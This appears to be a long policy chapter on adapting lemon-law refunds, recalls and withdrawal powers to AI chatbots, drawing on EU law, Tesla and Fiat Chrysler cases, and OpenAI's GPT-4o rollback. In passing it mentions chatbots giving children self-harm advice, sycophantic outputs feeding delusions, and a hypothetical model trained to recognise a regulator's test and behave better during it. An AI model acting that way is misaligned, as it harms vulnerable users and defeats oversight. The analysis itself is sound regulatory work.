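EU consumers already have something close to a lemon law for software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually known as the Digital Content Directive, has applied since January 2022 to digital content and services, which would ordinarily include a chatbot subscription. If the service doesn't match the contract or what consumers can reasonably expect, the company must first fix it for free within a reasonable time. If a fault appears after a single attempt at repair, the consumer can demand a price reduction or end the contract. If a fault is serious enough, the consumer can end the contract without waiting for a repair.

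The directive also deals with several problems that American customers face. A general "as is" clause has little effect, because the consumer must be told of a specific shortcoming and accept it expressly and separately. Advertising helps define what the consumer can expect. If a fault appears in a continuing service, the company must prove that the service was up to standard at the time.

The directive's refund rules suit subscriptions better than California's formula does. The company has 14 days to repay the fees for the period when the service was defective, plus anything the consumer paid in advance. California's formula gave the subscriber $60 because she reported the defect after four months. If the chatbot had been defective from her first day, she would get all $140 under the directive, no matter when she noticed. She could also retrieve most of what she had created on the service,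 free and in a common machine-readable format, which would make switching easier.

Free users also have rights if the company uses their personal data for more than supplying the service and meeting its legal duties. They can demand a repair, or end the contract and take their content with them, but they get no refund because they paid nothing. The directive gives no rights to business customers. It also excludes software that comes with goods such as cars, which falls under a separate EU sales directive.

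It is less clear that a safety defect would qualify. The directive measures a service partly by what is normal for services of the same type, so a developer might argue that its chatbot gives dangerous advice no more often than its rivals do. A paying consumer also can't end the contract over a minor fault. The company has to prove that the fault is minor, but it might succeed if the customer is, for example, an accountant who uses the chatbot only to draft letters. The list of safety-relevant behaviours proposed earlier would settle both whether a safety failure counts as a defect and whether it is minor.

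Another article covers changes beyond those needed to keep a service up to standard. If such a change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, she has 30 days to leave without charge, unless the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the standard. The patient whose chatbot stops discussing illness after a safety update could claim this right. The developer would answer that the update was a necessary repair, so the article doesn't apply. She could reply that a chatbot that won't discuss illness is itself below standard, and it is hard to say who would win.

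Regulation 2023/988 has more generous refund terms. In a product safety recall, the company must normally offer the consumer at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund. The refund must be at least the price the consumer paid, with no deduction for use. If the company doesn't complete the repair or replacement within a reasonable time, or causes the consumer significant inconvenience, the consumer is always entitled to a refund. This is a lemon-law remedy attached to a recall, although the European Union doesn't set a number of repairs or days after which the refund is due.

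The regulation also bars companies from playing down the danger in a recall notice with phrases such as "in rare situations". Chatbot developers would find this difficult, since their worst failures are rare per conversation. The notice must also tell consumers to stop using the product immediately, which would make as much sense for a chatbot with a life-threatening defect as it does for a faulty heater. It is doubtful whether the regulation covers hosted chatbots, because its drafters mostly had physical products in mind.

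Business customers rely on their contracts. Cloud providers commonly promise a level of availability and give *service credits*, discounts on a later bill, when they miss it. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the credit for missing that target is 10%, a firm that pays $2,000 a month gets $200 off, usually only if it files a claim. The contract often rules out any other compensation. Some negotiated contracts add probably the nearest thing to a lemon law that companies have written for themselves, a right to leave without penalty after repeated failures, such as missing the target in three months out of six.

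These clauses measure only whether the system responds, so a tutoring app that promptly gives a child self-harm advice counts as fully available. A large customer could negotiate a similar clause for safety, with a right to end the contract if the model fails two independent tests in a year, but a small firm has to accept the developer's standard terms.

### Refunds for Tesla's Full Self-Driving

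The longest public dispute over refunds for AI software concerns Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance package that Tesla sold for thousands of dollars on the understanding that updates would improve it. Drivers still have to supervise it. Most of the refund claims are about a feature that Tesla never delivered, whereas lemon laws deal with failed repairs, but the claims show how hard it is to get money back for software that doesn't work as promised.

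Some individual owners have won refunds. In July 2025, Electrek's *Tesla was forced to reimburse Full Self-Driving in arbitration* reported that an arbitrator had made Tesla repay a customer after finding that the company had failed to deliver the Full Self-Driving package. The customer got back $10,000 after a year of arbitration, according to Tangermann's *Judge Finds Tesla Has Failed to Deliver Full Self-Driving*.

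Ben Gawiser, a Texas owner, took the cheaper route of a small-claims court. Electrek's *This Tesla owner won $10k in court for Tesla's FSD lies* reports that he paid $10,000 for the Full Self-Driving package with a new Model 3 in August 2021 and asked for a refund in November 2025. His complaints included that the car had stopped in the middle of the road and failed to slow for a school zone. Tesla said it could offer only a service visit to check that the system was working. Filing and serving the suit cost him $72.88. Tesla didn't respond, and on April 1, 2026 he won a default judgment for $10,672.88, which covered the package, tax and court fees.

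The court made no deduction for the years Gawiser had used the package. That is fair if he never received what he paid for, but a lemon law would probably have reduced his refund for the miles he drove before his first complaint. His case is a weak precedent because the court never weighed Tesla's side. In May 2026 the company was still asking for more time, and Gawiser had applied for an order that would let officers seize and sell some of Tesla's property.

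Owners suing as a group have done worse. On October 16, 2026, a US appeals court threw out orders that had let thousands of California buyers sue together over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The judges thought there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, as reported in Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

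On October 29 a Seoul court rejected claims by 88 Tesla owners for refunds of the "Full Self-Driving" package. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026), the court found that Tesla had never promised driving without human intervention and had already supplied some of the package's functions. It also found that further features depended on technical progress and regulatory approval, and that buyers knew they could take a long time. AI developers could easily adopt this reasoning, since a promise to make a chatbot safer as research allows gives a court very little to enforce.

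Other cases are still open. Ten owners in China are seeking refunds and triple damages. According to Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025), an Australian class action also alleges that cars brake suddenly for no reason. It had reached the exchange of evidence by August 2026, with no settlement. Thousands of European owners have signed up to a Dutch collective claim.

Owners of older Teslas may be waiting for something that software can't provide. In April 2026 Elon Musk said that cars with the company's third-generation computer, like Gawiser's, would need new hardware to drive themselves. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla passed over a popular question about those upgrades on its October call, while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year. By then Tesla sold the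 package only by subscription, so a new customer who wants a refund will be asking for monthly fees rather than $10,000.

The group claims ran into questions about what Tesla had promised and which buyers had seen the promise. A refund duty based on the statutory list of safety-relevant behaviours would avoid both questions, since every customer with the defective version would qualify.

### What a refund does for safety

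Refunds make failed repairs expensive, which gives the developer a reason to repair defects properly. If the chatbot developer has ten million subscribers and owes each of them $60, the defect costs it $600 million, so a $50 million repair is worth making. But if subscribers have to apply and only 2% do, the bill falls to $12 million, and paying refunds is cheaper than fixing the chatbot. The developer already has its subscribers' payment details, so a lemon law could require it to refund them all automatically.

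Even then, the cost depends on what customers pay, not on how dangerous the defect is. Ten million subscribers on a $200 plan would receive ten times as much as the same number on the $20 plan for the same defect, and a developer with only free users would owe nothing. A developer with both plans could reduce what it owes by moving a troublesome feature from the paid plan to the free one, where more children would find it. Civil penalties could correct for this, since a court or regulator can set them based on the harm.

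A car buyback also protects other people to some extent. The manufacturer takes the dangerous car back, and in California it generally can't resell the car until it has fixed the defect, disclosed it to the next buyer and warranted for a year that the car is free of it. The car's title is also permanently marked "Lemon Law Buyback". An AI subscriber who takes a refund returns nothing, and the developer can immediately sell someone else access to the same model.

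An AI law could borrow the resale rule by making the developer warn new customers about any defect that has led to refunds. It could also borrow California's ban on making buyers keep quiet about a car's problems to get a buyback. These rules would help people choosing a chatbot but would do little for a child already using one.

Refunds may make a defect harder to detect. The customers who ask for their money back are often the ones who noticed and reported the problem. After they leave, complaints may fall even though the failure rate hasn't changed.

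The chatbot in the earlier example gave children dangerous self-harm advice about 1,000 times a day. If refunds persuaded 5% of its users to leave and the rest kept using it as before, it would still give such advice about 950 times a day until the developer repaired the model or removed it for everyone.

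## Withdrawing a model from everyone

Lemon laws deal with one bad car at a time. That makes sense for cars, because Ana Reyes's hatchback may lose its power steering while her neighbour's identical car runs for ten years without trouble. A defect in an AI model is in every copy, so a remedy for one customer doesn't reach the others.

The federal car recall statute has a rule for defects that a whole fleet shares, and that rule is a better starting point for withdrawing an AI model than any state lemon law.

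### When a recall repair fails

Section 30120 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets out what a manufacturer owes once it has to notify owners of a safety defect. The manufacturer chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price less a reasonable allowance for depreciation. It will normally prefer a repair because that costs least.

A manufacturer that doesn't repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it or refund the price. Failure to repair it adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in is *prima facie* evidence that the manufacturer took an unreasonable time, which is enough to prove the point unless the manufacturer rebuts it. The government can extend the 60 days for good cause, but must publish its reason first.

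Suppose Reyes brings in her hatchback on March 1 under a steering recall, and the steering still cuts out on April 30. Under California's lemon law, it would matter whether the dealer had made two repair attempts or four. A single failed repair is enough under the recall statute once 60 days have passed.

The statute also restricts supply. A dealer can't deliver a new car with the defect until it is repaired. Rental companies must stop renting affected cars within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or 48 hours if it covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. But if no repair is available yet and the notice describes a temporary change that eliminates the risk, a company can make that change and keep renting the cars.

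The rental rule fits chatbots better than the sales rule because a developer supplies a hosted model again each time somebody sends a message, rather than handing it over once. Under a version of the rental rule, the developer would have a day or two to stop supplying the defective function, unless it could make a temporary change that removed the danger.

Under a neighbouring section, *49 USC 30116*, a manufacturer must buy back a car from a dealer if a defect comes to light before the dealer has sold it. The manufacturer must pay the price the dealer paid, plus transport and at least 1% of that price per month. A bank is in a similar position if it has paid a developer in advance for a model that the bank can no longer safely offer.

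### Buying back a fleet

NHTSA used the failed-repair clause against Fiat Chrysler in 2015. The company had recalled Ram trucks that could suddenly lose steering control, and owners complained that dealers had no parts. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) records that the company "steadfastly denied" restricting parts for two of the recalls. Dealers' documents showed that it had restricted them and cancelled some back orders. In February 2014 the company told dealers to return the repair parts because of doubts about their quality, which effectively stopped the recall, and it didn't tell NHTSA.

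In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of July 2015, Fiat Chrysler admitted that it had failed to repair trucks adequately within a reasonable time in three recalls. It agreed to offer owners of the unrepaired trucks a buyback at the original price, less depreciation, plus a premium of 10%. Owners qualified regardless of how many times they had taken their trucks to a dealer. NHTSA insisted on the buyback because it had no confidence in the company's repair plans, according to Claims Journal (2015).

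The buyback offer covered only unrepaired trucks, which The Detroit Bureau put at about 193,000. U.S. DOT (2015), the federal transport department, had announced buybacks for the owners of more than half a million vehicles, but FCA (2015) corrected this the same day. The agency couldn't verify the company's count, since one of its complaints was that the company tracked repairs poorly. The civil penalty began at $105 million and rose to $175 million that December.

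The buyback probably didn't get many more trucks repaired or off the road. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 13V-527* (2016) covers one of the three recalls, in which the company wrote to owners in May 2015. By the end of June 2016, the company had remedied 22,610 of 36,151 trucks, or 63%. A larger recall in the group had reached 58% at a similar point after its letters, before the company offered any buyback, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 13V-529* (2015). Parts shortages slowed the larger recall, so the buyback may not explain any of the five-point difference. The counts also don't separate repurchased trucks from repaired ones.

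Volkswagen's buyback did much better. After regulators exposed the software that cheated on emissions tests, the company agreed to settlements covering more than 550,000 American diesel cars. Most owners could sell the car back or keep it with an approved modification and some compensation. The Federal Trade Commission's *Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020) puts the total repaid at more than $9.5 billion, with payments on over 88% of the cars. Of the people who had the choice and completed a claim, 86.2% gave up the car.

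Two differences probably explain most of the gap. First, Volkswagen's payments covered the car's full retail value and other losses, and owners who owed more than the car was worth could have their loans forgiven, according to the FTC. Second, the settlement required Volkswagen to modify or remove 85% of its 2.0-litre cars by June 2019 or pay $85 million for each percentage point it fell short, according to the EPA. Green Car Reports (2018) found that it had met the target about a year early. Fiat Chrysler, by contrast, could satisfy its order by mailing the offer and paying whoever accepted.

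Neither company got every car back. Even a small buyback can stall, because owners have to come forward. In 2021 Volkswagen issued a recall to buy back 46 internal company cars it had sold without checking that they met safety standards, according to *Volkswagen Recall 01F1* on CarComplaints.com. Five years later it had dealt with 17 of them, NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V321* (2026) shows.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every user in an afternoon without anyone having to come forward. Withdrawal is harder when business customers have pinned an old version and don't want to move. The Fiat Chrysler order is a useful precedent for these cases. The company offered owners of some older Jeeps with fire-prone fuel tanks a $100 gift card to bring them in for repair, and owners of the oldest ones could instead trade in the car for $1,000 above its market value. The Spokesman-Review's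 *Fiat Chrysler to buy back trucks as part of recall deal* reported at least 75 deaths in fires after crashes involving the Jeeps, though the company maintained they were as safe as comparable vehicles. A developer could similarly pay customers to leave a defective version before switching it off.

### Powers to take an AI system off the market

The EU's AI Act distinguishes *withdrawal*, which stops further supply, from *recall*, which takes back or disables systems already in use. Switching off a hosted chatbot does both. The table compares three of the Act's provisions with the orders to delete models that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained in the United States.

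| Power | Applies from | Trigger | Who decides | Does a failed repair matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | The company has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act | The company | There is no count |
| AI Act, Article 79 | August 2, 2026 | A regulator finds that a risky system breaks the Act | A national regulator, or the European Commission's AI Office for some systems | Yes, one inadequate correction is enough |
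| AI Act, Article 93 | August 2, 2026 | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | The European Commission | Not formally |
| FTC deletion orders | Used since 2019 | The company built or used a model unlawfully | The FTC, usually in a settlement | Not formally |

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the company that puts a high-risk system on the market to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately if it doesn't comply with the Act. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't on the list, and driving software falls mostly under vehicle law. The EU postponed the high-risk duties this year, so Article 20 won't apply until the end of 2027.

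Article 79 is the closest to a lemon law. If the company hasn't made an adequate correction within 15 working days, the regulator must impose provisional measures, such as a ban, withdrawal or recall. This duty arises after one failed repair, and the deadline is shorter than the 60 days in American recall law. The weakness of Article 79 is that the regulator has to identify a rule in the Act that the system breaks, and the Act has no general ban on dangerous advice. Its ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm might cover a chatbot that coaches a child in self-harm, but a developer would dispute that the chatbot was manipulating anyone.

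Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a *general-purpose model*, a large model on which companies build many different systems. This is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding promises instead. After several failed repairs, a developer would presumably have trouble getting another promise accepted, although the article doesn't require the Commission to count failed repairs. The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power yet.

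The American orders mostly concern how a company got its data, so the deleted models may have worked perfectly well. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models it had developed with data from children under 13.

The FTC's December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more relevant. The FTC alleged that the company's facial-recognition system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed or accused innocent customers as a result. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and it can't use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It must also stop using any similar system it later adopts if it can't control the risks to customers. That last condition is a duty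 to withdraw a system when the company fails to fix a problem, though it binds only Rite Aid and doesn't specify a number of attempts.

State attorneys general have asked chatbot companies for something similar. On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, mainly about outputs that flatter users or feed their delusions (Attorneys General, 2025). Their third request is that the companies use well-documented recall procedures to recall a product "if you cannot stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs". They cite the federal consumer product regulator's recall checklist as an example of such procedures.

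This is probably the closest American officials have come to asking for a lemon rule for AI models. It would have companies recall a model from all users if they failed to repair it. But "cannot stem" sets no fixed number of repair attempts, just as "reasonable" set none before 1982, so a company that has shipped six failed patches can still maintain that the seventh will work. The letter does suggest responding to high-risk outputs within 24 hours, logging incidents publicly and notifying users who were exposed. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists January 16, 2026 as the deadline for the companies to commit to the changes. The request is not legally binding, although the attorneys general warned that inadequate safeguards might violate their states' existing laws.

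### GPT-4o was withdrawn twice

OpenAI's response to its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a developer can act when it wants to. Two days after the release, the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. No regulator was involved. The rollback caused users little disruption because they had used the update for only a few days and the previous version was ready to run.

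The previous version also had serious problems, if the allegations in a lawsuit are true. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on April 11, two weeks before the flattering update. The suit therefore concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, and the rollback returned everyone to one of them. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no court has decided the case. Even so, a rollback removes the newest defect without showing that the older version is safe.

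Withdrawing the model altogether was much harder. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, but restored it for subscribers within days after protests. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had the qualities people liked in it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

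Many of them objected and signed petitions, and some described losing a friend or partner the day before Valentine's Day. This time OpenAI went ahead. It had given two weeks' notice, after giving none in August, and users had had six more months to get used to the model's successors. OpenAI didn't present the retirement as a safety measure, and it withdrew the model only from ChatGPT, leaving it available to software developers for the time being.

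The protests are evidence of real loss, but they are hard to weigh. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The model's warmth presumably helped some of them who were lonely. But several lawsuits allege that it also drew vulnerable users away from their families and into delusions, and those users might protest as loudly as anyone. A regulator shouldn't use the number of objections to measure how safe or useful a model is. It should require the developer to provide notice, a way to export conversations, and crisis support for people who take the loss badly.

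Giving notice delays the withdrawal. Two weeks' notice is reasonable when retiring a model that works, but if the model is helping children plan suicide, it would mean two more weeks of failures. In that case, the support would have to come after the model is switched off.

### What people would use instead

Italy tried suspending a whole chatbot in 2023. Its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data and to the lack of age checks, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks until it had made changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks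 rose.

So the disruption was sharp but short, partly because people found ways to keep using the banned system, which also made the ban less effective. A worldwide withdrawal by the developer would be harder to evade because users couldn't connect through another country. It would also leave firms without the model their products depend on, and some disabled users might find no adequate replacement.

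Whether withdrawal makes people safer depends on where they go. The chatbot in the earlier example has 500,000 conversations a day with children about self-harm and fails in 0.2% of them, or 1,000 a day. Suppose the developer switches it off and four in five of those conversations move to other chatbots. If these fail at 0.02%, there will be 80 failures a day instead of 1,000. If the children end up on poorly made companion apps that fail 1% of the time, there will be 4,000. In general, if a share *s* of the conversations moves elsewhere, withdrawal reduces failures only when

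> substitute's failure rate < defective system's failure rate ÷ *s*

which here is 0.2% ÷ 0.8, or 0.25%.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of a safe answer, which might be considerable for a child with nobody else to ask, but it shows what a regulator should find out before ordering a withdrawal. For Grok's image editing, the answer was fairly clear because its competitors did well in the Reuters test. Removing that function would also have taken away little that people had good reason to want.

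### Restrict, roll back, suspend, withdraw

Most defects don't call for withdrawing the whole model. California kept Waymo off the freeways but allowed it on city streets, and a law for AI systems could have similar intermediate steps. The table sets out a possible escalating series of steps for a defect that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. It draws on the car rules and the tests and deadlines proposed earlier, but no statute or bill contains it.

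| Step | Evidence for moving up to it | Evidence for moving back down |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the function | A detailed report that the developer or regulator can reproduce, or can't rule out within 24 hours | A repair passes the independent test |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The failure rate rose after an identifiable update, and the earlier version passes the test | A new version passes the test for both the original defect and the regression |
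| Suspend the system | Failures stay above the permitted rate despite a restriction or rollback, or neither is possible | A repair passes the test, and failures stay below the limit as users return in stages |
| Withdraw the version | Two repairs have failed, and no restriction keeps failures below the limit | None for that version; a successor must pass the test before release |

Restricting a function needs the least evidence because it is easy to reverse. If the report is wrong, users have lost the function for a day or so. But the restriction has to remove the danger, and xAI did not achieve that by limiting Grok's image editing to subscribers.

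A rollback can be less disruptive than a restriction, so when an update is clearly to blame, the developer should be able to roll back without first restricting the model. The GPT-4o case shows why the earlier version has to pass the same test before the developer restores it.

Suspension takes the whole system offline, and is justified only when the danger can't be separated from the rest. A chatbot's photo editor is easy to switch off alone, but its tendency to agree with a delusional user can affect every conversation, so there may be no function to restrict. After a set period, perhaps 45 days, the regulator should have to either lift the suspension or give reasons for extending it. Otherwise a system could stay suspended indefinitely because nobody wanted to take responsibility for reinstating it.

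Requiring withdrawal after two failed repairs would match California's number for life-threatening defects. A defect that only garbles spreadsheets would never lead to withdrawal, since a refund is enough. The count of failed repairs should carry over to any successor, so that a developer couldn't clear its record by renaming the model.

A regulator sometimes has to skip steps. A single failure could be bad enough to justify immediate suspension, as with the California DMV's power over imminent hazards. Deception should also shorten the process. Volkswagen's owners didn't have to wait for several failed repairs, because the company had designed its software to defeat the emissions test. If a developer is caught training a model to recognise the regulator's test and behave better during it, the regulator can't judge the next repair in the usual way and should suspend the model immediately.

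### The slow way back

Returning from a suspension takes longer than the table suggests, at least for a very popular system. The illustrative limit for a life-threatening defect was ten expected failures a month, or one in 1.5 million for a system with 15 million relevant conversations a month. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this limit takes about 4.5 million conversations without a failure. If people had to read them all, at a minute each, it would take 75,000 hours.

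The developer can instead return the system in stages, since releasing to a small audience requires less proof. At 1% of its former traffic, the system would have 150,000 relevant conversations a month, and 45,000 test conversations without a failure would be enough to allow that. Each tenfold increase in the audience then takes 90 days without a failure, so the system would be back to full size after about six months. Doubling the audience every 18 days would shorten this to about four months.

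Many developers would see a six-month wait as equivalent to withdrawal, because their customers would have left. A regulator could shorten the wait by accepting realistic simulated conversations as part of the evidence, or by tolerating a few failures as the model returns to service. Either choice would be a judgment about risk, and the regulator should say so openly instead of pretending that a week of good behaviour had proved that the repair worked.

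### Copies that nobody can call back

Everything so far assumes that the developer runs the model. Many developers also publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't switch off those copies and usually has no list of who has them.

Withdrawing a model achieves little once other people have copied its weights, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator released in 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in the public dataset used to train the model. It recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing versions without safety measures. In August 2024, the company Runway removed the model from its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, without a public explanation. Other users had already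 made copies, and anyone can still download one.

People had also built thousands of modified models on top of it. A fine-tuned model normally keeps most of what the original learned, including its faults. Some faults can also pass between models through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model, so the risk is greatest when a developer trains a replacement from the same base on the withdrawn version's outputs.

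A law can still restrict the use of some downloaded copies. Most people use AI through a company's website or app, and a regulator can order that company to stop offering a defective model, no matter where the company got the weights. This follows the recall statute, which binds dealers and rental companies as well as manufacturers. The law could also require the original developer to stop distributing the weights, publish a corrected version and warn the deployers it knows about. None of this will stop someone who runs the old model at home and wants the dangerous behaviour.

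That permanence has some advantages. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from a user who depends on it, and an outside engineer can repair it without waiting for the developer. But the ladder's upper steps don't work for these models, so the independent test for any safety-relevant behaviour on the statutory list would have to come before release. Waiting for two repairs to fail would be pointless if most people never install them.

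### A public record of withdrawn models

When a manufacturer buys back a car as a lemon, the buyback can stay on the car's record. California permanently marks the title, and Florida's attorney general publishes *Resale Vehicle* records of individual cars. One entry, for a 2016 Fiat 500, gives the car's identification number, the manufacturer responsible, the buyback date of April 27, 2018, and the arbitration board that handled the claim. Someone offered that Fiat ten years later could quickly look up its history.

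AI models have nothing as good. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the models they are retiring, with dates and suggested replacements, but these are meant to help programmers plan and generally don't show whether a model had a safety defect. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will be slightly better, since companies must enter each system's status and "recalled" is one of the options.

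A useful record would name the defect and list the failed repairs, with their dates and the step of the ladder the developer had reached. It would identify the exact version by its cryptographic hash. Unlike a car's identification number, which stays the same for life, a model's hash changes with a single fine-tuning run, so each entry would also need to name the model from which the version descended. A hospital choosing a medical chatbot could then find out that the chatbot's base model had a withdrawn ancestor and ask the vendor for test results on that defect.

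While people can still run the model, the record should leave out the exact prompts that caused the failure, because anyone with downloaded weights could use them to reproduce it. The record should also distinguish developers that withdrew a model voluntarily from those that a regulator ordered to do so. If both got the same mark, a company that found a defect first would have a reason to retire the model quietly and call the change an upgrade.

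## Notice, proof and enforcement

Most lemon-law rights take effect only when a buyer enforces them. Ana Reyes would have repair orders, a claim worth tens of thousands of dollars and probably a lawyer whose fees the manufacturer might have to pay. A chatbot subscriber would have some screenshots and a claim for about $60.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

In California, the manufacturer's duty to refund or replace a car begins when the last reasonable repair fails, whether or not the buyer asks. In practice, most buyers have to ask, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1755* (2024), an analysis of a bill to change lemon-law procedure. Reyes would start by writing to the manufacturer. If it refused, she could apply for arbitration or sue.

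Many manufacturers pay for their own arbitration schemes. California certifies these schemes, and the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Certified Arbitration Program* (2019) describes them as free to the buyer. A decision usually takes about 40 days. If Reyes accepts it, the manufacturer must comply, and if she rejects it, she can still sue. According to the *2021 Audit of BBB AUTO LINE*, a review of the largest national scheme, state lemon laws typically bind the manufacturer to a decision the buyer accepts, although the Magnuson-Moss Act doesn't require this.

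Buyers don't entirely trust arbitration that the manufacturer pays for. In the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *2025 Consumer Satisfaction Survey Results* (2026), only 45% of respondents rated the arbitrator's fairness and neutrality as satisfactory or better. This is weak evidence, because only 98 of 1,191 people responded, and those who lost may have been more likely to respond.

Connecticut runs its own arbitration and pays for it partly with a $3 fee on each new car. According to the Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *Lemon Law Annual Report 2025*, the programme received 165 cases that year, up from 80 in 2021. It found 24 ineligible and scheduled hearings for the other 141. Of those, 80% ended in a refund or replacement, 11% in a cash settlement that let the owner keep the car, and 9% in no action. Buyers got back $8.17 million, or roughly $72,000 for each refund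 or replacement. Vermont's programme is much smaller, and the Vermont DMV's *Lemon Law* page lists 13 decisions for consumers in fiscal 2024, worth $525,683 in total.

A California buyer who sues and wins can recover her attorney's fees, and she doesn't have to pay the manufacturer's if she loses. If the manufacturer's refusal was willful, the court can add a civil penalty of up to twice her damages. The owner of the $48,000 car in the earlier example was due $43,200 before taxes and incidental costs. With the maximum penalty, the manufacturer would owe her $129,600 plus attorney's fees, so it has good reason to pay a strong claim early.

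### California's crowded courts

Those fees and penalties also make lemon cases attractive to lawyers. Californians filed about 4,500 lemon cases in 2015 and 22,655 in 2023, when these made up almost a tenth of civil filings in Los Angeles County. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary wrote that annual filings had nearly doubled since the courts lifted their pandemic rules. Its figures show a rise of 52% between 2022 and 2023, but a manufacturers' defence lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *New lemon law rules fuel surge in lawsuits, spark criticism from attorneys* (2025) said filings doubled between 2021 and 2023. He counted 30,190 in 2024.

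Each side blames the other for the increase. Ford sued several lemon-law attorneys in 2025, alleging a scheme to collect more than $100 million in bogus fees, according to Legal Newsline (2026). It claimed that some of them had billed for more than 24 hours in a day. A judge dismissed the suit for good in March 2026, finding no racketeering conspiracy. In a 2022 case, a California appeals court wrote that Fiat Chrysler's American company operated "in open defiance" of the state's warranty law.

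The legislature responded in 2024 with AB 1755, which made three main changes to procedure:

- A buyer who wants civil penalties must first write to the manufacturer, summarise the car's problems and repairs, demand a buyback or replacement, and wait 30 days before suing.
- The manufacturer owes no penalties if it makes a proper offer within 30 days of receiving the letter and completes the refund or replacement within 60. These terms are in Counsel Stack's *California § 871.24*.
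- In a lawsuit, both sides must hand over a standard set of documents within 60 days of the manufacturer's formal answer and attend mediation within 150 days.

A buyer who wants only a refund or replacement can still sue without first giving written notice. But the law also shortened the deadline for suing from four years after the warranty ends to one year, with a limit of six years from delivery.

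The bill divided carmakers. General Motors sponsored it together with the state's main association of trial lawyers, and Ford, Stellantis and the California Judges Association supported it. As part of the sponsors' deal, a business group dropped a ballot measure that would have capped lawyers' contingency fees, and the lawyers agreed not to pursue rival measures. Toyota, Honda and other manufacturers objected that the bill would enrich buyers' lawyers and let a buyer sell the car, which is the main evidence, before the case was over. Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety, an advocacy group, objected that owners without lawyers wouldn't know they had to send a formal letter.

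Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1755 on condition that a second bill would make the new procedure optional for manufacturers. The second bill, SB 26, became law in April 2025. Manufacturers that opt in are bound for five years, and the old rules apply to the rest. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 26* (2025), General Motors, the trial lawyers and a group of manufacturers that included Toyota and Tesla all supported the bill. The consumer group opposed it because the companies that had wanted AB 1755 would obviously opt in. Joseph Kaufman, who represents buyers, told the Daily Journal that he knew of no other statute that was "optional at the election of the guilty party". Ford and General Motors opted in while Toyota and Honda stayed out (CalMatters, 2025), so a Californian's rights now depend on the brand of car she buys.

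The early results are poor. The defence lawyer counted 19,359 filings in the first half of 2025, a pace of more than 38,000 a year. The notice rule only took effect on July 1, so this count isn't a fair test of it, and the shorter time limit may have hurried some buyers into court. But filings for the full year in Los Angeles and Orange counties were also high, at more than 21,000, nearly four times the 2021 figure.

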